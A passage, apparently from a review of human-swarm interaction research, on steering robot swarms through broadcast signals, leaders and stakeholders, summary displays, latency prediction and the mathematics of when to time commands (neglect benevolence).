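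On two of the maps, the researchers varied the swarm from 50 to 200 robots. Their trend lines put both methods at about 690 points with 50 robots. With 200, selection fell to about 570 and beacons to about 465. The larger swarms were no less capable overall, since the researchers gave each robot a shorter range and slower collection to compensate, and autonomous programs scored about the same at every size. Participants' effort stayed constant, as expected under O(1) control, but their scores fell. They gave roughly as many instructions to 200 robots as to 50, so each instruction affected more robots.

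It is also unclear, given how the autonomous programs performed, whether the operators helped. The simplest program made the robots wander at random, as they would have if an operator had given no commands after the start. On the open map, it collected 64 percent of the available information, compared with 49 percent for people selecting robots and 38 percent for people placing beacons. On the three most complicated maps, people's results did not differ significantly from those of random wandering. The best program for each map collected between 42 and 75 percent, more than either group did on that map.

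That comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants. The better programs sent robots towards any person they detected, and the participants' library had no such behaviour. Kolling and colleagues estimate that reproducing it with beacons would take about 225 actions in five minutes. A behaviour that suited the task would probably have helped more than a better way of giving commands. The participants' performance also dropped less than the programs' did on the map with rooms and narrow corridors, so an operator may be more useful when the swarm meets conditions its designers didn't expect.

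Training might reduce the gap between the two methods. A misplaced beacon keeps hurting performance until the operator notices it, which probably makes beacons harder for beginners. Two people who had helped build the system generally scored higher than the students, but even they did better with selection in six of the seven missions.

### Sending every robot the same signal

Broadcast control sends the same steering signal to every robot, and the operator can change it continuously with a joystick. This is the only practical method for some microscopic robots, because they are too small to carry computers and a magnetic field moves them all together.

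Shahrokhi, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics*, prove what such a signal can and can't control. The reason is easiest to see with two robots on a line, at positions x₁ and x₂. The signal u gives both the same acceleration:

x₁″ = u and x₂″ = u

Subtracting one equation from the other gives (x₁ − x₂)″ = 0, which does not contain u. If the robots start at rest relative to each other, the gap between them stays the same whatever the operator does. Their average position has acceleration u, so the operator can move it anywhere. The same is true for any number of robots. The operator can use obstacles to change the gaps, because a wall can stop one robot while another keeps moving.

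Steering the centre of a swarm is enough for some tasks. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) introduced SwarmControl.net, a website where anyone could steer simulated robots. Shahrokhi and colleagues later analysed three years of its results from thousands of players. In one game, players used between 1 and 500 robots to push a block through an S-shaped maze. They were fastest with about 130 robots and slowed only gradually as the number increased.

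Players also coped well with random disturbances, which lengthened the game by only 40 percent at up to twice the strength of the control signal. In a game with 100 particles, players who saw only the average position finished faster than those who saw every particle. The site recorded times only for completed games, so these results leave out players who gave up and are of little use for judging how often people failed.

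The contrast with the foraging experiment is probably because pushing a block needs the particles in one place, while foraging needs robots in many places at once. Shahrokhi and colleagues also used what they learned from the games to design automatic controllers, which they tested on 100 small robots called kilobots. In these tests, the kilobots followed the direction of a light.

Robots with their own sensors can combine a broadcast signal with local rules. The operator sets the swarm's direction and speed with a joystick, while the robots keep their distance from each other and from obstacles. In Nunnally, Walker and colleagues' *Using Coverage for Measuring the Effect of Haptic Feedback* (2013), operators searching for targets could feel the obstacles through the joystick as well as see the swarm on a screen. With this feedback, they covered significantly more ground in all but one environment,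 where they did no worse. A companion paper, *Using Haptic Feedback in Human Robotic Swarms Interaction* (2013), also found that the feedback helped in some environments and did no harm in others.

The force on the joystick was the average of the forces repelling the robots from obstacles. When a swarm enters a narrow corridor, the left wall pushes some robots to the right and the right wall pushes others to the left. These forces can cancel out in the average, so the operator may feel very little even though the robots are running out of room.

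### When only part of the swarm should act

Many jobs require some robots to act differently from the rest, such as entering a building while the others watch the exits. With behaviour selection, the operator can give a group of robots its own behaviour. But the operator must know where those robots are, and the system must be able to message them separately.

Giving part of the swarm different parameters is riskier. Couzin and colleagues varied the speed, turning rate and zone sizes of individuals within a group, and found that the group tended to break up if the differences were too large. Smaller differences can change where individuals end up in the group. An operator who changes the zone sizes of ten robots may therefore move them within the group without making them do a separate job. *Fluidic Body* avoids mixing settings by giving each swarm its own fluid. Its developers demonstrated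 two swarms on one table, but a different person controlled each.

An operator can use a beacon to direct part of the swarm without identifying individual robots, as long as the right ones are near it. The beacon can't select exactly ten robots, or one with a thermal camera, unless the designers add such conditions to the signal. If thirty robots are near the door when the operator places a beacon there, all thirty may go in.

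A signal broadcast to all robots cannot single out any of them if they respond identically. Some engineers have built microrobots that differ physically, for example by responding to different frequencies of a magnetic field, so that one signal moves them differently. Shahrokhi and colleagues report that random disturbances outweigh these differences in groups of more than a few tens of robots.

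## Steering a swarm through a few leaders

An operator can steer a swarm by controlling one or a few leaders and letting the robots' local rules spread the effect to the rest. The operator needs a radio link only to the leaders, and steering one leader takes the same effort whether ten robots follow it or a thousand. But a larger swarm usually takes longer to respond, and some of its members may never respond.

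### How a command spreads from robot to robot

In the simplest model, each robot has a value x, such as its speed, and senses the values of its neighbours. A follower keeps moving its value towards theirs, while the operator fixes the leader's value:

follower i: dxᵢ/dt = the sum of (xⱼ − xᵢ) over all its neighbours j

leader: dx/dt = 0

Suppose four robots travel in a line at 5 metres per second, each sensing only the robots next to it. The operator speeds up robot 1, at one end of the line, to 9 metres per second. Only robot 2 reacts at first, since the neighbours of robots 3 and 4 are still moving at 5. Once robot 2 has sped up a little, robot 3 starts to speed up too, followed by robot 4.

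The followers can't settle at a speed in between. They stop changing speed only when each one's speed equals the average of its neighbours' speeds. The slowest follower can meet that condition only if its neighbours are just as slow, and their neighbours too, and so on along the links. In a connected group, a chain of links joins every robot to every other, so the leader must also be moving at this speed. Even the slowest follower must therefore be moving at 9.

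How fast the group gets there depends on who senses whom. The graph Laplacian is a matrix that records this, with a row and a column for each robot. Each diagonal entry is the robot's number of neighbours, the entry for each pair of neighbours is −1, and the rest are 0. Deleting the leader's row and column leaves the followers' part, L_F. If d is the list of differences between the followers' values and the leader's, the averaging rule becomes:

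dd/dt = −L_F d

Some patterns of differences keep their shape as they shrink, in proportion to e^(−λt), where λ is an eigenvalue of L_F. Any set of differences is a mix of these patterns. The pattern with the smallest eigenvalue fades last, so that eigenvalue sets the rate at which the group converges, as *Optimal k-Leader Selection for Coherence and Convergence Rate in One-Dimensional Networks* (2016) explains. In the line of four, the rate depends heavily on which robot leads:

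| | Robot 1 leads (end of the line) | Robot 2 leads (second place) |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of L_F | (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1), (0, −1, 1) | (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, −1), (0, −1, 1) |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Time for the slowest pattern to shrink to 1% | 23 units | 12 units |

The figure of 0.38 comes from the slowest pattern when robot 2 leads, in which robot 4's speed differs from the leader's by about 1.618 times as much as robot 3's does. If robot 3's difference is d, the rule changes it at a rate of −2d + 1.618d = −0.382d, and robot 4's difference shrinks in the same proportion. Moving the leader one place along the line nearly doubles the speed of the response.

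Longer lines respond much more slowly. With 100 robots and a leader at the end, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.00025, so the response is nearly 800 times slower than in the line of four. Putting the leader in the middle makes it about four times faster, which is still very slow. A line is a poor arrangement because no robot has more than two neighbours. *On the Smallest Eigenvalue of Grounded Laplacian Matrices* (2014) relates the rate to the number of links between leaders and followers and to bottlenecks in the network. In this model, the rate can't exceed the number of those links divided by the number of followers. A single leader with six neighbours in a swarm of 100 therefore has a rate of at most 6/99, about 0.06, however well the other robots are connected.

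### Choosing leaders as the network changes

With several leaders, how much each one helps depends on which other robots lead. If robot 2 already leads the line of four, making robot 1 a second leader leaves the rate at 0.38, because robots 3 and 4 are no closer to a leader than before. Choosing robot 3 or robot 4 instead raises the rate to 1.

Testing every possible set of leaders is impractical for large swarms, since there are about 75 million ways to choose five leaders from 100 robots. *Minimizing Convergence Error in Multi-Agent Systems via Leader Selection* (2013) offers faster methods. If the network is fixed, the leaders they select perform within a provable bound of the best set. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning each new leader reduces the followers' error by less when the swarm already has many leaders.

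Leaders' positions also matter in swarms with more realistic movement. In *Effect of Leader Placement on Robotic Swarm Control* (2017), Tiwari, Jain and colleagues simulated groups of 50 and 100 robots making a 90-degree turn. Leaders in the middle or around the edge usually turned the group faster than leaders at the front. With 50 robots, the fastest arrangement took about 8 seconds, while the slowest, with 15 percent of the robots leading from the front, took 47. With 100 robots, the slowest arrangement of front leaders averaged 99.4 seconds with a 100-second limit, so most of those groups probably never finished the turn. Adding leaders helped most until they made up about 30 percent of the swarm.

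The operator can't choose the leaders just once, because robots gain and lose neighbours as they move. In *Human Control of Robot Swarms with Dynamic Leaders*, Walker, Amraii and colleagues (2014) had software choose new leaders during the mission so that every robot stayed within a set number of links, or hops, of a leader. A line of 30 robots would need ten leaders to keep every robot within one hop, six for two hops, five for three hops and four for four hops.

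Participants had to move the swarm to goals that appeared during the mission. They reached far fewer goals when every robot was guaranteed to be within two hops of a leader than when every robot was within one, but going from two hops to three made no significant difference. A companion study, *Control of Swarms with Multiple Leader Agents* (2014), tested up to four hops and found the same result. A designer who can't put every robot next to a leader may therefore lose little by using even fewer leaders, at least when the robots sense each other accurately. When there were sensing errors, participants in the companion study had more trouble as the leaders became sparser.

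### Leaders that followers recognise

In the averaging model, followers treat the leader as just another neighbour. Designers can instead mark leaders so that the other robots recognise and obey them. Amraii, Walker and colleagues (2014), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Leadership in Influencing the Behavior of Swarms*, compared the two approaches:

- With recognised leaders, each robot copies the leader's speed and direction, or those of a neighbour that has already copied them. The researchers call this flooding.
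- With unrecognised leaders, each robot matches the average speed and direction of all the neighbours it senses. The researchers call this consensus.

Flooding is much faster than consensus. In a line of 100 robots, flooding carries a command from one end to the other in 99 copies, whereas consensus dilutes it at every link by averaging. People steering a simulated swarm between goal points did significantly better with flooding. Consensus kept the swarm more cohesive and better connected. *Human Control of Leader-Based Swarms* (2013), an earlier study by the same group, found that consensus also had some advantages at low speeds.

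Unrecognised leaders probably cope better when the robots' sensors are inaccurate, because a robot that averages over several neighbours cancels out part of the error. If it copies just one neighbour, it also copies that neighbour's error and adds its own, so the errors can build up along the chain.

The experiments only partly support this. In Amraii and colleagues' simulations, consensus tolerated noise slightly better than flooding, but in their trials with human operators, sensing error hurt both equally. Walker and colleagues tested several changing leaders and found that error hurt flooding more than consensus. In their survey, Kolling and colleagues summarise this work as showing that recognised leaders were better overall, but unrecognised leaders were better under significant sensing error. Recognised leaders therefore seem the better default, though averaging is an option for swarms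 whose sensors are poor or whose members must stay close together.

### Leaders, predators and stakeholders

An operator can also steer a swarm with robots that repel those nearby. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* (Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues, 2011) compared these robots, called predators, with leaders, which attract nearby robots. Both kinds followed only the operator's commands and ignored the rest of the swarm.

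In a simulated school of 100 fish based on Couzin's model, the average fish was under a leader's influence about 75 percent of the time, but under a predator's less than a third of the time, because fish stay close to a leader and swim out of a predator's range. The school also ate more food under a leader, and the one person who did the steering found a leader easier to use. Predators are more useful for dividing a group or keeping it away from a dangerous place.

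The same report compared steering the fish with a predator to setting their parameters. In every test, the fish ate all the food sooner when the operator set their parameters so that they all spread out. But this method took much longer when the food was in a few large piles, while the predator's time stayed fairly constant because it could hold the school at one pile. One operator did five runs of each test, so this is more a case study than a measurement of what people can do.

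Another of their experiments shows why a physical robot may be a better leader than a virtual one. Two operators directed 100 simulated robots to tasks that appeared at random. They either dragged a virtual point that attracted the robots around it, or sent a destination to one of ten physical leaders. The physical leaders did better even with perfect communication, because an operator could send one off and turn to the next task. Their performance fell only slowly as the share of operator messages lost rose to 99 percent. A physical leader needs to receive its order only once and then attracts its neighbours directly, whereas robots can follow a virtual point only while the operator's messages get through. The simulation assumed that robots always sensed each other perfectly, so it tested only the link from the operators to the robots.

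Leaders work less well with a ring, because a leader that heads for the goal tends to leave the ring behind. Goodrich and colleagues therefore introduced stakeholders, members that respond to both the operator and the rest of the swarm. A stakeholder works out the direction it would take from its neighbours, then adds a pull towards the operator's goal. In a ring, it keeps circling but spends most of its time on the side nearest the goal, which gradually shifts the whole ring.

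One or two steered robots, whether leaders or stakeholders, had very little effect on a group of 50 others. With five or more, stakeholders brought groups closer to the goal than leaders did. For an ordinary flock, the extra complication of using stakeholders may not be worthwhile. *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* (Brown, Goodrich and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier user study in which people performed equally well with leaders and stakeholders, and worse with predators.

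A ring can also follow ordinary leaders if its members never lose sight of them. With unlimited attraction range and 30 or 50 leaders for 80 followers, the ring sometimes fell behind, turned into a flock, caught up with the leaders and became a ring again. This unprogrammed change of formation could save the operator a command, but a surveillance team that is supposed to keep circling would stop without being told to.

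### Switching between a ring and a flock

When a swarm has two stable formations at the same settings, as in Couzin's simulations, steered robots can push it from one to the other. Brown, Kerman and Goodrich tested this in *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors* (2014) with 100 simulated robots, at a setting where random starts produced a ring about as often as a flock. The number of steered robots, called stakeholders, ranged from 10 to 100.

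The operator's command is a point on the map, which can influence a stakeholder in either of two ways. Under attraction, the point partly replaces the pull of its neighbours' positions, and the stakeholder still aligns with their headings. Under orientation, the point partly replaces their headings, and the stakeholder is still attracted to their positions. Each change of formation needs a different method:

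| Change | Steering by attraction | Steering by orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Flock to ring, with a point close to the flock | Works with enough stakeholders that give the operator enough weight | Steered robots may circle in opposite directions, and the ring often forms only after steering stops |
| Ring to flock, with a point far away | The flock stretches out and usually turns back into a ring after steering stops | Works, and the flock stays a flock |

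More control did not always produce a better ring. When many stakeholders responded only to the operator's point and not to the attraction of their neighbours, they circled it in a tight bunch and became a flock again when released. Robots that circle in opposite directions could also collide head-on. The interface could offer "ring" and "flock" as commands and select the method automatically, so the operator needn't remember which method suits which change.

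This approach may need far more than a few steered robots. Brown and colleagues found that the number of steered robots, which they call stakeholders, needed for a reliable switch rose rapidly as the swarm grew from 100 to 400 robots. They then gave the other robots a quorum rule, which makes a robot pay more attention to stakeholders once it senses more than a threshold number of them. With the threshold at zero, so that sensing one stakeholder was enough, the number needed stayed roughly constant as the swarm grew.

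A low threshold also makes the swarm easier to disrupt, since a few faulty or captured stakeholders could switch the whole group. A higher threshold gives some protection, but the operator then has to steer more robots to get a response. Designers have to make this trade-off before the mission. The study used simulated robots and a fixed program in place of the operator, so it shows which commands can work but not whether people would give them well.

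Brown and colleagues had eight people turn a simulated flock of 100 robots to a new heading. The flock turned at about 3 degrees per second with 40 stakeholders (the robots being steered) and 4.9 with 70. The researchers estimate that correcting a 5-degree error would take about 11 seconds with 40 and 5 with 70. The results suggest that an operator can still turn a flock by steering fewer robots, but has to keep steering for longer.

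They used these times to predict how many flocks one person could handle, applying the fan-out estimate with a flock in place of a robot and observation time added to interaction time. Thirty-three people then tried to keep four flocks within 5 degrees of changing target headings. In the easiest condition, they kept an average of 2.9 flocks on course for at least half of the time, while the prediction was four. In the hardest, where they steered 40 robots per flock and could see only two, they kept an average of 0.5 on course, while the prediction was one.

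### Herding a swarm that can't receive commands

All of these methods need robots programmed with suitable rules. Bird flocks near an airport, schools of fish and somebody else's drone swarm have no such rules, but an operator can still influence them from outside, as a shepherd uses a dog to move sheep.

The person who steered Goodrich and colleagues' predator learned to keep it behind the school and circle round to adjust the school's direction. In a later herding experiment by Yadav and colleagues, from November 2026, a robot helper could do this itself. The 25 simulated animals moved away from the helper when it came close and otherwise responded only to each other. Twenty-four people each had 90 seconds per trial to drive as many animals as possible into a pen.

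In one condition, participants steered the helper with a joystick. In the other, they pressed buttons for four commands based on those for sheepdogs: flank left, flank right, drive and stop. The software worked out where the helper should go using the smallest polygon with no inward corners that enclosed the flock. For "drive", the helper went to a point behind the flock, on the line from the pen through the flock's centre. The point's distance from the centre was the flock's radius plus a safety margin, and the software updated this point as the flock moved. For "flank", the helper circled the flock at a safe distance.

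Participants penned about 20 animals with the commands and 10 with the joystick. They also rated their workload lower with the commands (9.7 versus 11.9 on a 21-point scale). Tightly packed flocks were easier to herd with either method. The researchers had expected the commands to help more with loose flocks, but found no significant evidence of this.

The software had the positions of the pen and every animal, which gave the commands a large advantage. "Drive" solved much of the task for participants. The result is good evidence for giving a helper that information, but it doesn't show that buttons are better than a joystick when both have the same assistance. Outdoors, the helper would have to find the animals with its own sensors or an overhead camera, and some would be out of sight. The field in the experiment was also flat and had no obstacles.

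Ten of the 24 participants preferred the joystick despite scoring lower with it, and 14 wanted a combination of the two. One participant found the helper's arcs too tight and asked for a way to adjust them. An operator who sees a gap in a fence that the software missed would similarly need to take over.

### When leaders fail or disagree

A leader can fail without stopping the swarm. If it loses radio contact with the operator but keeps moving, the followers continue to obey its last command. If it drops out altogether, the remaining robots in the averaging model keep adjusting to each other until they settle on the average of their speeds at the moment it dropped out. The swarm may look orderly to a distant operator even though nobody is steering it.

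The leader that gives the fastest response can also be the one whose loss most disrupts the swarm. In the line of four, robot 2 gives a faster response than robot 1, but losing it cuts robot 1 off from robots 3 and 4. Losing robot 1 leaves the other three connected. A swarm whose robots have many neighbours is less vulnerable, and choosing a new leader automatically would help in either case, as long as the operator can reach the replacement.

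A swarm can split even when every leader works. A part with no leader adds a zero eigenvalue to the followers' block of the Laplacian, so that part may never reach the leader's value, however long the operator waits. Frequent commands can cause such a split. Followers that treat a leader as an ordinary neighbour can also cause one, because some may follow the leader while others stay with the group. A hop guarantee puts a leader in every part, but the operator may then have two swarms to manage.

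A split flock could also put the herding helper in the wrong place. Even one animal that strayed from a loose flock could shift the calculated centre, so Yadav and colleagues changed the software to leave groups of fewer than three out of the calculation. This kept the helper in the right place for the main flock but abandoned the strays. Shepherds often use several dogs to keep a flock together, and one participant asked for extra helpers to round up the separate groups.

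Leaders can steer a swarm in different directions if the operator gives them conflicting commands or if one misses the latest update. Under averaging, each follower settles between the leaders' values. If the leaders at the two ends of the line of four hold headings of 0 and 90 degrees, the followers settle at 30 and 60, and all four robots move apart. Averaging is useful when the values are positions, because it spaces the followers evenly between the leaders. With recognised leaders, each follower would probably copy whichever command reached it first, and the swarm would split into two groups. The split is useful if the operator meant to send the groups to different places, but a missed radio message could produce the same movement.

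## Seeing the state of a swarm and timing the next command

To command a swarm as a unit, the operator needs a usable picture of its present state, some idea of where it is heading, and a sense of when to step in. Most experiments on these questions come from one research group at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, which tested people with simulated robots.

### How much of the swarm the operator has to see

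The obvious display shows every robot, but it needs frequent reports from all of them, and cheap robots working underwater or at long range may not have the bandwidth. Nunnally, Walker and colleagues tested how well people perform when the display shows less, in *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations*.

Twenty-five participants guided 30 simulated robots around an open area, looking for six coloured targets, and had to work out which region of the map held each one. They clicked on a point and the robots headed towards it. Each robot misjudged the direction by a random error with a standard deviation of 60 degrees, then corrected itself by repeatedly averaging its heading with those of neighbours within four metres. Everyone completed three ten-minute trials with different displays:

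- With low capacity, one robot reported at a time. The screen showed the last 21 reports, so some positions were old and some robots were missing.
- With medium capacity, the robots pooled their positions and headings and sent a summary. The screen showed the swarm's centre, an ellipse for its spread, and a number for how much the headings disagreed.
- With high capacity, every robot's position appeared and changed every half second.

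People did as well with the summary as with every robot's position, and worse with the scattered reports. *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues* (Nunnally, Walker and colleagues, 2012) reports the same ordering for the search task. Participants also gave fewer commands when capacity was low, probably because they had to wait for enough robots to report before they could tell what the swarm was doing.

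The low-capacity display was out of date as well as sparse, so its poor result doesn't show that people need to see many robots' positions. The summary was up to date and showed directly whether the robots had agreed on a heading, which people with the full display had to judge by watching 30 symbols. But the summary depended on robots that could communicate well with each other. It reduces the data sent to the operator by increasing communication within the swarm.

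The same centre and spread can also describe very different swarms. Suppose half the robots are at one end of a 100-metre street and half at the other. Their centre is in the middle, where there are no robots, and the standard deviation of their positions is 50 metres. A swarm spread evenly along 173 metres of street has the same centre and standard deviation. Nunnally and colleagues' display reduced this problem by letting groups that had broken away send their own reports. A summary can hide a fault in a single robot even when the swarm stays together.

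### Making up for delay

Even a complete display misleads the operator if its data is late, as CCAST's commanders found when position data arrived half a minute old. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people searched a 100-metre square with 40 simulated robots. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm was of little use.

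Each participant worked once without delay and twice with a delay of ten seconds in each direction. In one of the delayed trials, the screen also showed where each robot was predicted to be 20 seconds after its last report, assuming it continued in a straight line at the robots' constant speed of half a metre per second. The report was already ten seconds old and a new command would take another ten seconds to arrive, so participants could see roughly where the robots would be when the command reached them.

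| Average per participant | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, out of 40 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The delay significantly reduced the number of targets people found. With the prediction, the number did not differ significantly from that found without a delay. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the prediction made up for the whole delay, because with only 21 people a real loss of one target could easily go undetected. Walker and colleagues also compared each delayed condition only with the undelayed one.

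This display treated each robot as if its neighbours had no effect on it, although Kolling and colleagues describe the display as taking the swarm's dynamics into account. Its predictions would therefore be least accurate just after a command, while the robots were still turning to match each other. A display that simulated how the robots average their headings could do better at that point, but it would need data on which neighbours each robot could sense.

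### Recognising what the swarm is doing

An operator who can see the robots still has to interpret their movement. In *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, Walker (2017) showed 72 online participants videos of 2,048 simulated robots. Some of the robots gathered, flocked or dispersed, while the rest moved at random. The random share started at 50 percent. After a correct answer, the share for that behaviour rose halfway to 100 percent, so two correct answers in a row raised it to 75 and then 87.5. After a wrong answer, it fell halfway back to 50.

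People could still name the behaviour when an average of 85 percent of the robots were moving at random, so about 300 of the 2,048 robots acting together were enough to make the pattern recognisable. Gathering was the easiest behaviour to recognise. Flocking was the only one that people who watched for longer were clearly better at recognising, which makes sense because the robots need time to align. Several participants deliberately avoided looking at individual robots. One wrote, "I tried to let my focus widen and not stare too hard."

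The 85 percent figure is probably slightly high, since lucky guesses counted as recognition. A bigger worry for display designers is that participants were worst at recognising videos in which every robot moved at random, and often saw a behaviour that wasn't there. An operator who makes the same mistake could leave a swarm alone, believing it is still flocking when it has stopped coordinating.

### Predicting where it will end up

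Walker then tested whether people could tell where a swarm was going. Twenty-six participants watched 256 robots gather, flock or disperse for 30 seconds, and drew the outline they expected the swarm to have at the end. They could revise the drawing as they watched. Each person saw every behaviour twice on each of four displays, making 24 trials. Walker scored a drawing by dividing the area it shared with the swarm's true outline by the total area the two covered.

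| Display | Average score |
|---|---|
| Every robot's position and heading | 50.5% |
| Centre, an ellipse around the swarm and a smaller one around its middle half | 51.2% |
| Up to eight robots on the edge of the swarm | 45.5% |
| A sample of robots from throughout the swarm | 46.9% |

People again did as well with the ellipses as with the full display, and significantly better with either than with a sample of robots. Showing every position and heading for 256 robots requires 768 numbers per update, while the centre and ellipses require 34 regardless of the number of robots. Participants still strongly preferred to see every robot, so an operator's preference is a poor guide to which display works.

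Scores also varied by behaviour, from 66 percent for dispersing to 43 for gathering and 40 for flocking. Walker points out that a slip of the finger lowers the score more when the swarm is small, so these differences don't necessarily show that people understand dispersing best. A circle drawn with a radius one metre too large scores 69 percent around a swarm with a radius of 5 metres, but 91 percent around one with a radius of 20 metres.

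Early predictions are more useful to an operator because they leave time to act, but they were particularly poor for flocking. In the first 15 seconds, people's drawings of where a flock would end up scored 25 percent. The best display during this period depended on the behaviour. People predicted gathering better with the ellipses than with the sample of robots from throughout the swarm, and dispersing better with the full display than with either sample. An interface could switch displays with the behaviour, though the differences Walker found, about five percentage points, may be too small to justify the confusion.

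Practice helps people predict the results of their own commands. Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose whether a scattered swarm should disperse or gather to cover as much ground as possible. Over 50 trials, their choices improved from about 60 percent correct to 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Sycara, Lebiere and colleagues, in *Abstraction of Analytical Models from Cognitive Models of Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, describe what appears to be the same experiment, with 48 online participants and 20 simulated robots. Before the 50 trials, participants had ten practice rounds in which they saw the results of both choices.

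The better choice depended mainly on the robots' starting layout. Widely scattered robots covered more ground by heading to a meeting point, and tightly packed ones by spreading out. By the end, people still chose wrong 20 percent of the time, but mostly when the two choices gave similar results, so these mistakes reduced the ground covered only slightly.

Some of the improvement may have come from memory. Every second layout in the last 20 trials was a slightly altered version of one from practice, for which participants had already seen both answers. Sycara and colleagues built a computer model that chose by retrieving similar past cases, and its results closely matched people's. If people learn this way, an operator's skill may not carry over to a swarm with different rules.

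### Why frequent commands can do harm

Unlike a robot working alone, a swarm can benefit when the operator leaves it for a while (neglect benevolence), because its members need time to reach agreement after each command. In Nunnally and colleagues' swarm, two neighbours whose headings are off by 60 degrees in opposite directions just after a command move apart at nearly 0.9 metres per second. If they start side by side and don't correct their headings, they lose contact in about five seconds. If they stay in contact and keep averaging their headings, their errors largely cancel out. A connected group of 30 ends up roughly 60/√30 = 11 degrees off course, compared with 27 degrees for a group of five. A new command gives every robot a new error, so the group loses this agreement and has to start averaging again.

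Walker and colleagues' experiment on delay provided the first evidence that operators can do harm in this way. Participants who saw the effect of each command only after a delay gave about a third fewer commands and kept the swarm better connected. Connectivity here is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian for the whole swarm. It is zero when the swarm is in separate pieces and generally rises as more links connect the robots.

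Later accounts overstate this evidence. Kolling and colleagues write that operators who gave frequent commands performed worse, but operators gave the most commands and found the most targets when there was no delay. Frequent commands were associated with a less cohesive swarm, but not with finding fewer targets. Because the delay itself also made searching harder, the averages can't show how the extra commands affected the number of targets found.

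The participants also had to decide when to order the robots to keep a set distance from their neighbours. This order held the swarm together but disrupted the robots' agreement on direction, because they inferred each other's headings from their movements. People who gave the order after most of their steering commands had a better-connected swarm, but it strayed further from the intended direction. Those who seldom gave it covered less ground, but their robots agreed on a direction after 74 percent of steering commands. The two groups found similar numbers of targets. How long to wait before giving the order therefore depends on whether the operator needs an accurate course or a compact swarm.

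Nunnally and colleagues found the opposite relationship between commands and connectivity. They had warned participants that a command given too soon could break up the swarm, yet the people who gave the most commands had the best-connected swarms. These people tended to click close to the swarm's centre, which drew the robots inwards. In Walker and colleagues' experiment, a steering command gave every robot the same compass direction, so it could not pull the swarm together. The number of commands is therefore a poor measure of interference unless we also know what each command makes the robots do.

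*Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2013) provides more direct evidence about performance. People searched for targets with a swarm that could either disperse by itself or go to points they chose. In complex environments with many obstacles and narrow passages, some human influence helped, but beyond a certain point, more of it made the results worse. This finding is about how much people intervened, so it doesn't show whether better timing would have made the extra commands useful.

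### Calculating the best moment

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) defines the idea mathematically. In Sycara's account, the definition requires the swarm's rules of motion, a command, a goal and a measure of performance, such as the time to reach the goal. A state of the swarm is neglect benevolent if giving the command in that state leads to a worse result than giving it later. The system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

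Nagavalli and colleagues proved that these states exist for a class of linear systems and produced an algorithm to calculate the best time to give the command. Sycara describes the proof as covering every stable linear system (one that settles down if left alone) whose rules stay the same over time. A system needs only one such state to meet the definition, so the proof doesn't show that waiting always helps.

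A single coordinate, x, is enough to show why waiting can help. It could be the position of the swarm's centre along a road. Suppose x starts at 10 and is settling towards 0 at a rate of 0.1 per second, when the operator learns that the new goal is 5:

before the command: dx/dt = −0.1x, so x = 10e^(−0.1t)

after the command: dx/dt = −0.1(x − 5)

If the operator gives the command at once, the distance to the goal is 5e^(−0.1t), which takes 10 × ln 50, or about 39 seconds, to shrink to 0.1. If the operator waits, the swarm passes 5 on its way to 0 after 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9 seconds, and a command at that moment makes it stay there.

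The old command gets the swarm to 5 sooner because the speed depends on the remaining distance. A swarm heading for 0 starts at 1 unit per second and is still moving at 0.5 when it passes 5. A swarm heading for 5 starts at only 0.5 and slows down all the way. If the operator gives the command after T seconds, when the swarm is at x(T), and it is not yet within 0.1 of the goal, the total time is:

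T + 10 × ln(|x(T) − 5| / 0.1)

| Operator gives the command after | Swarm settles within 0.1 of the goal after |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 39 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 6.9 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 8 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 11 seconds | 39 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 48 seconds |

Missing the best moment by about a second in either direction adds at least 15 seconds, and waiting 11 seconds is no better than acting at once. To have the swarm in place within 20 seconds, the operator must wait between about 6.2 and 7.6 seconds before giving the command. Sycara makes the general point that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the operator delays the command.

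A real swarm has many coordinates, which don't all reach their goals at the same time. Suppose a second robot starts at 8, follows the same rule and also has to stop at 5. It passes the goal after 4.7 seconds, while the first robot takes 6.9. If one command goes to both, the best time to send it is at about 5.9 seconds, when the first robot is 0.56 short of the goal and the second is 0.56 past it. Both are then in place after 23 seconds, which is much slower than 7 seconds but much faster than the 39 seconds they would need if the operator acted immediately.

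Sycara also reports a test in which physical robots changed formation in a room. The best time to give the command was after 20.6 seconds, and 10 seconds was too early. In another of her examples, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, but all the robots reached it when the operator waited.

### When waiting doesn't help

In the example with one coordinate, waiting helps only if the new goal lies between the swarm's present position and its old destination. If the new goal is 15, the swarm moves further from it every second. If the new goal is −5, the swarm is already moving towards it but would move faster under the new command, arriving in 50 seconds if the operator acts at once, compared with 53 after a seven-second wait. Waiting doesn't help with a swarm that has already settled either, because it isn't moving.

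The advantage in this example also disappears if the swarm travels at a constant speed and stops on arrival, because it then reaches 5 at the same time whether it was aiming for 5 or for 0. Some of the benefit of waiting therefore comes from a control rule that makes robots slow down long before they arrive. A designer might do better to change that rule than to train operators to work around it. Operators would still have a reason to wait, because a swarm can break apart if its members haven't yet agreed on a direction.

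An operator also shouldn't wait if the old command is taking the robots into danger. The calculation covers only its measure of performance, and the time to reach a goal leaves out the chance of hitting a wall on the way.

### Can people learn the timing?

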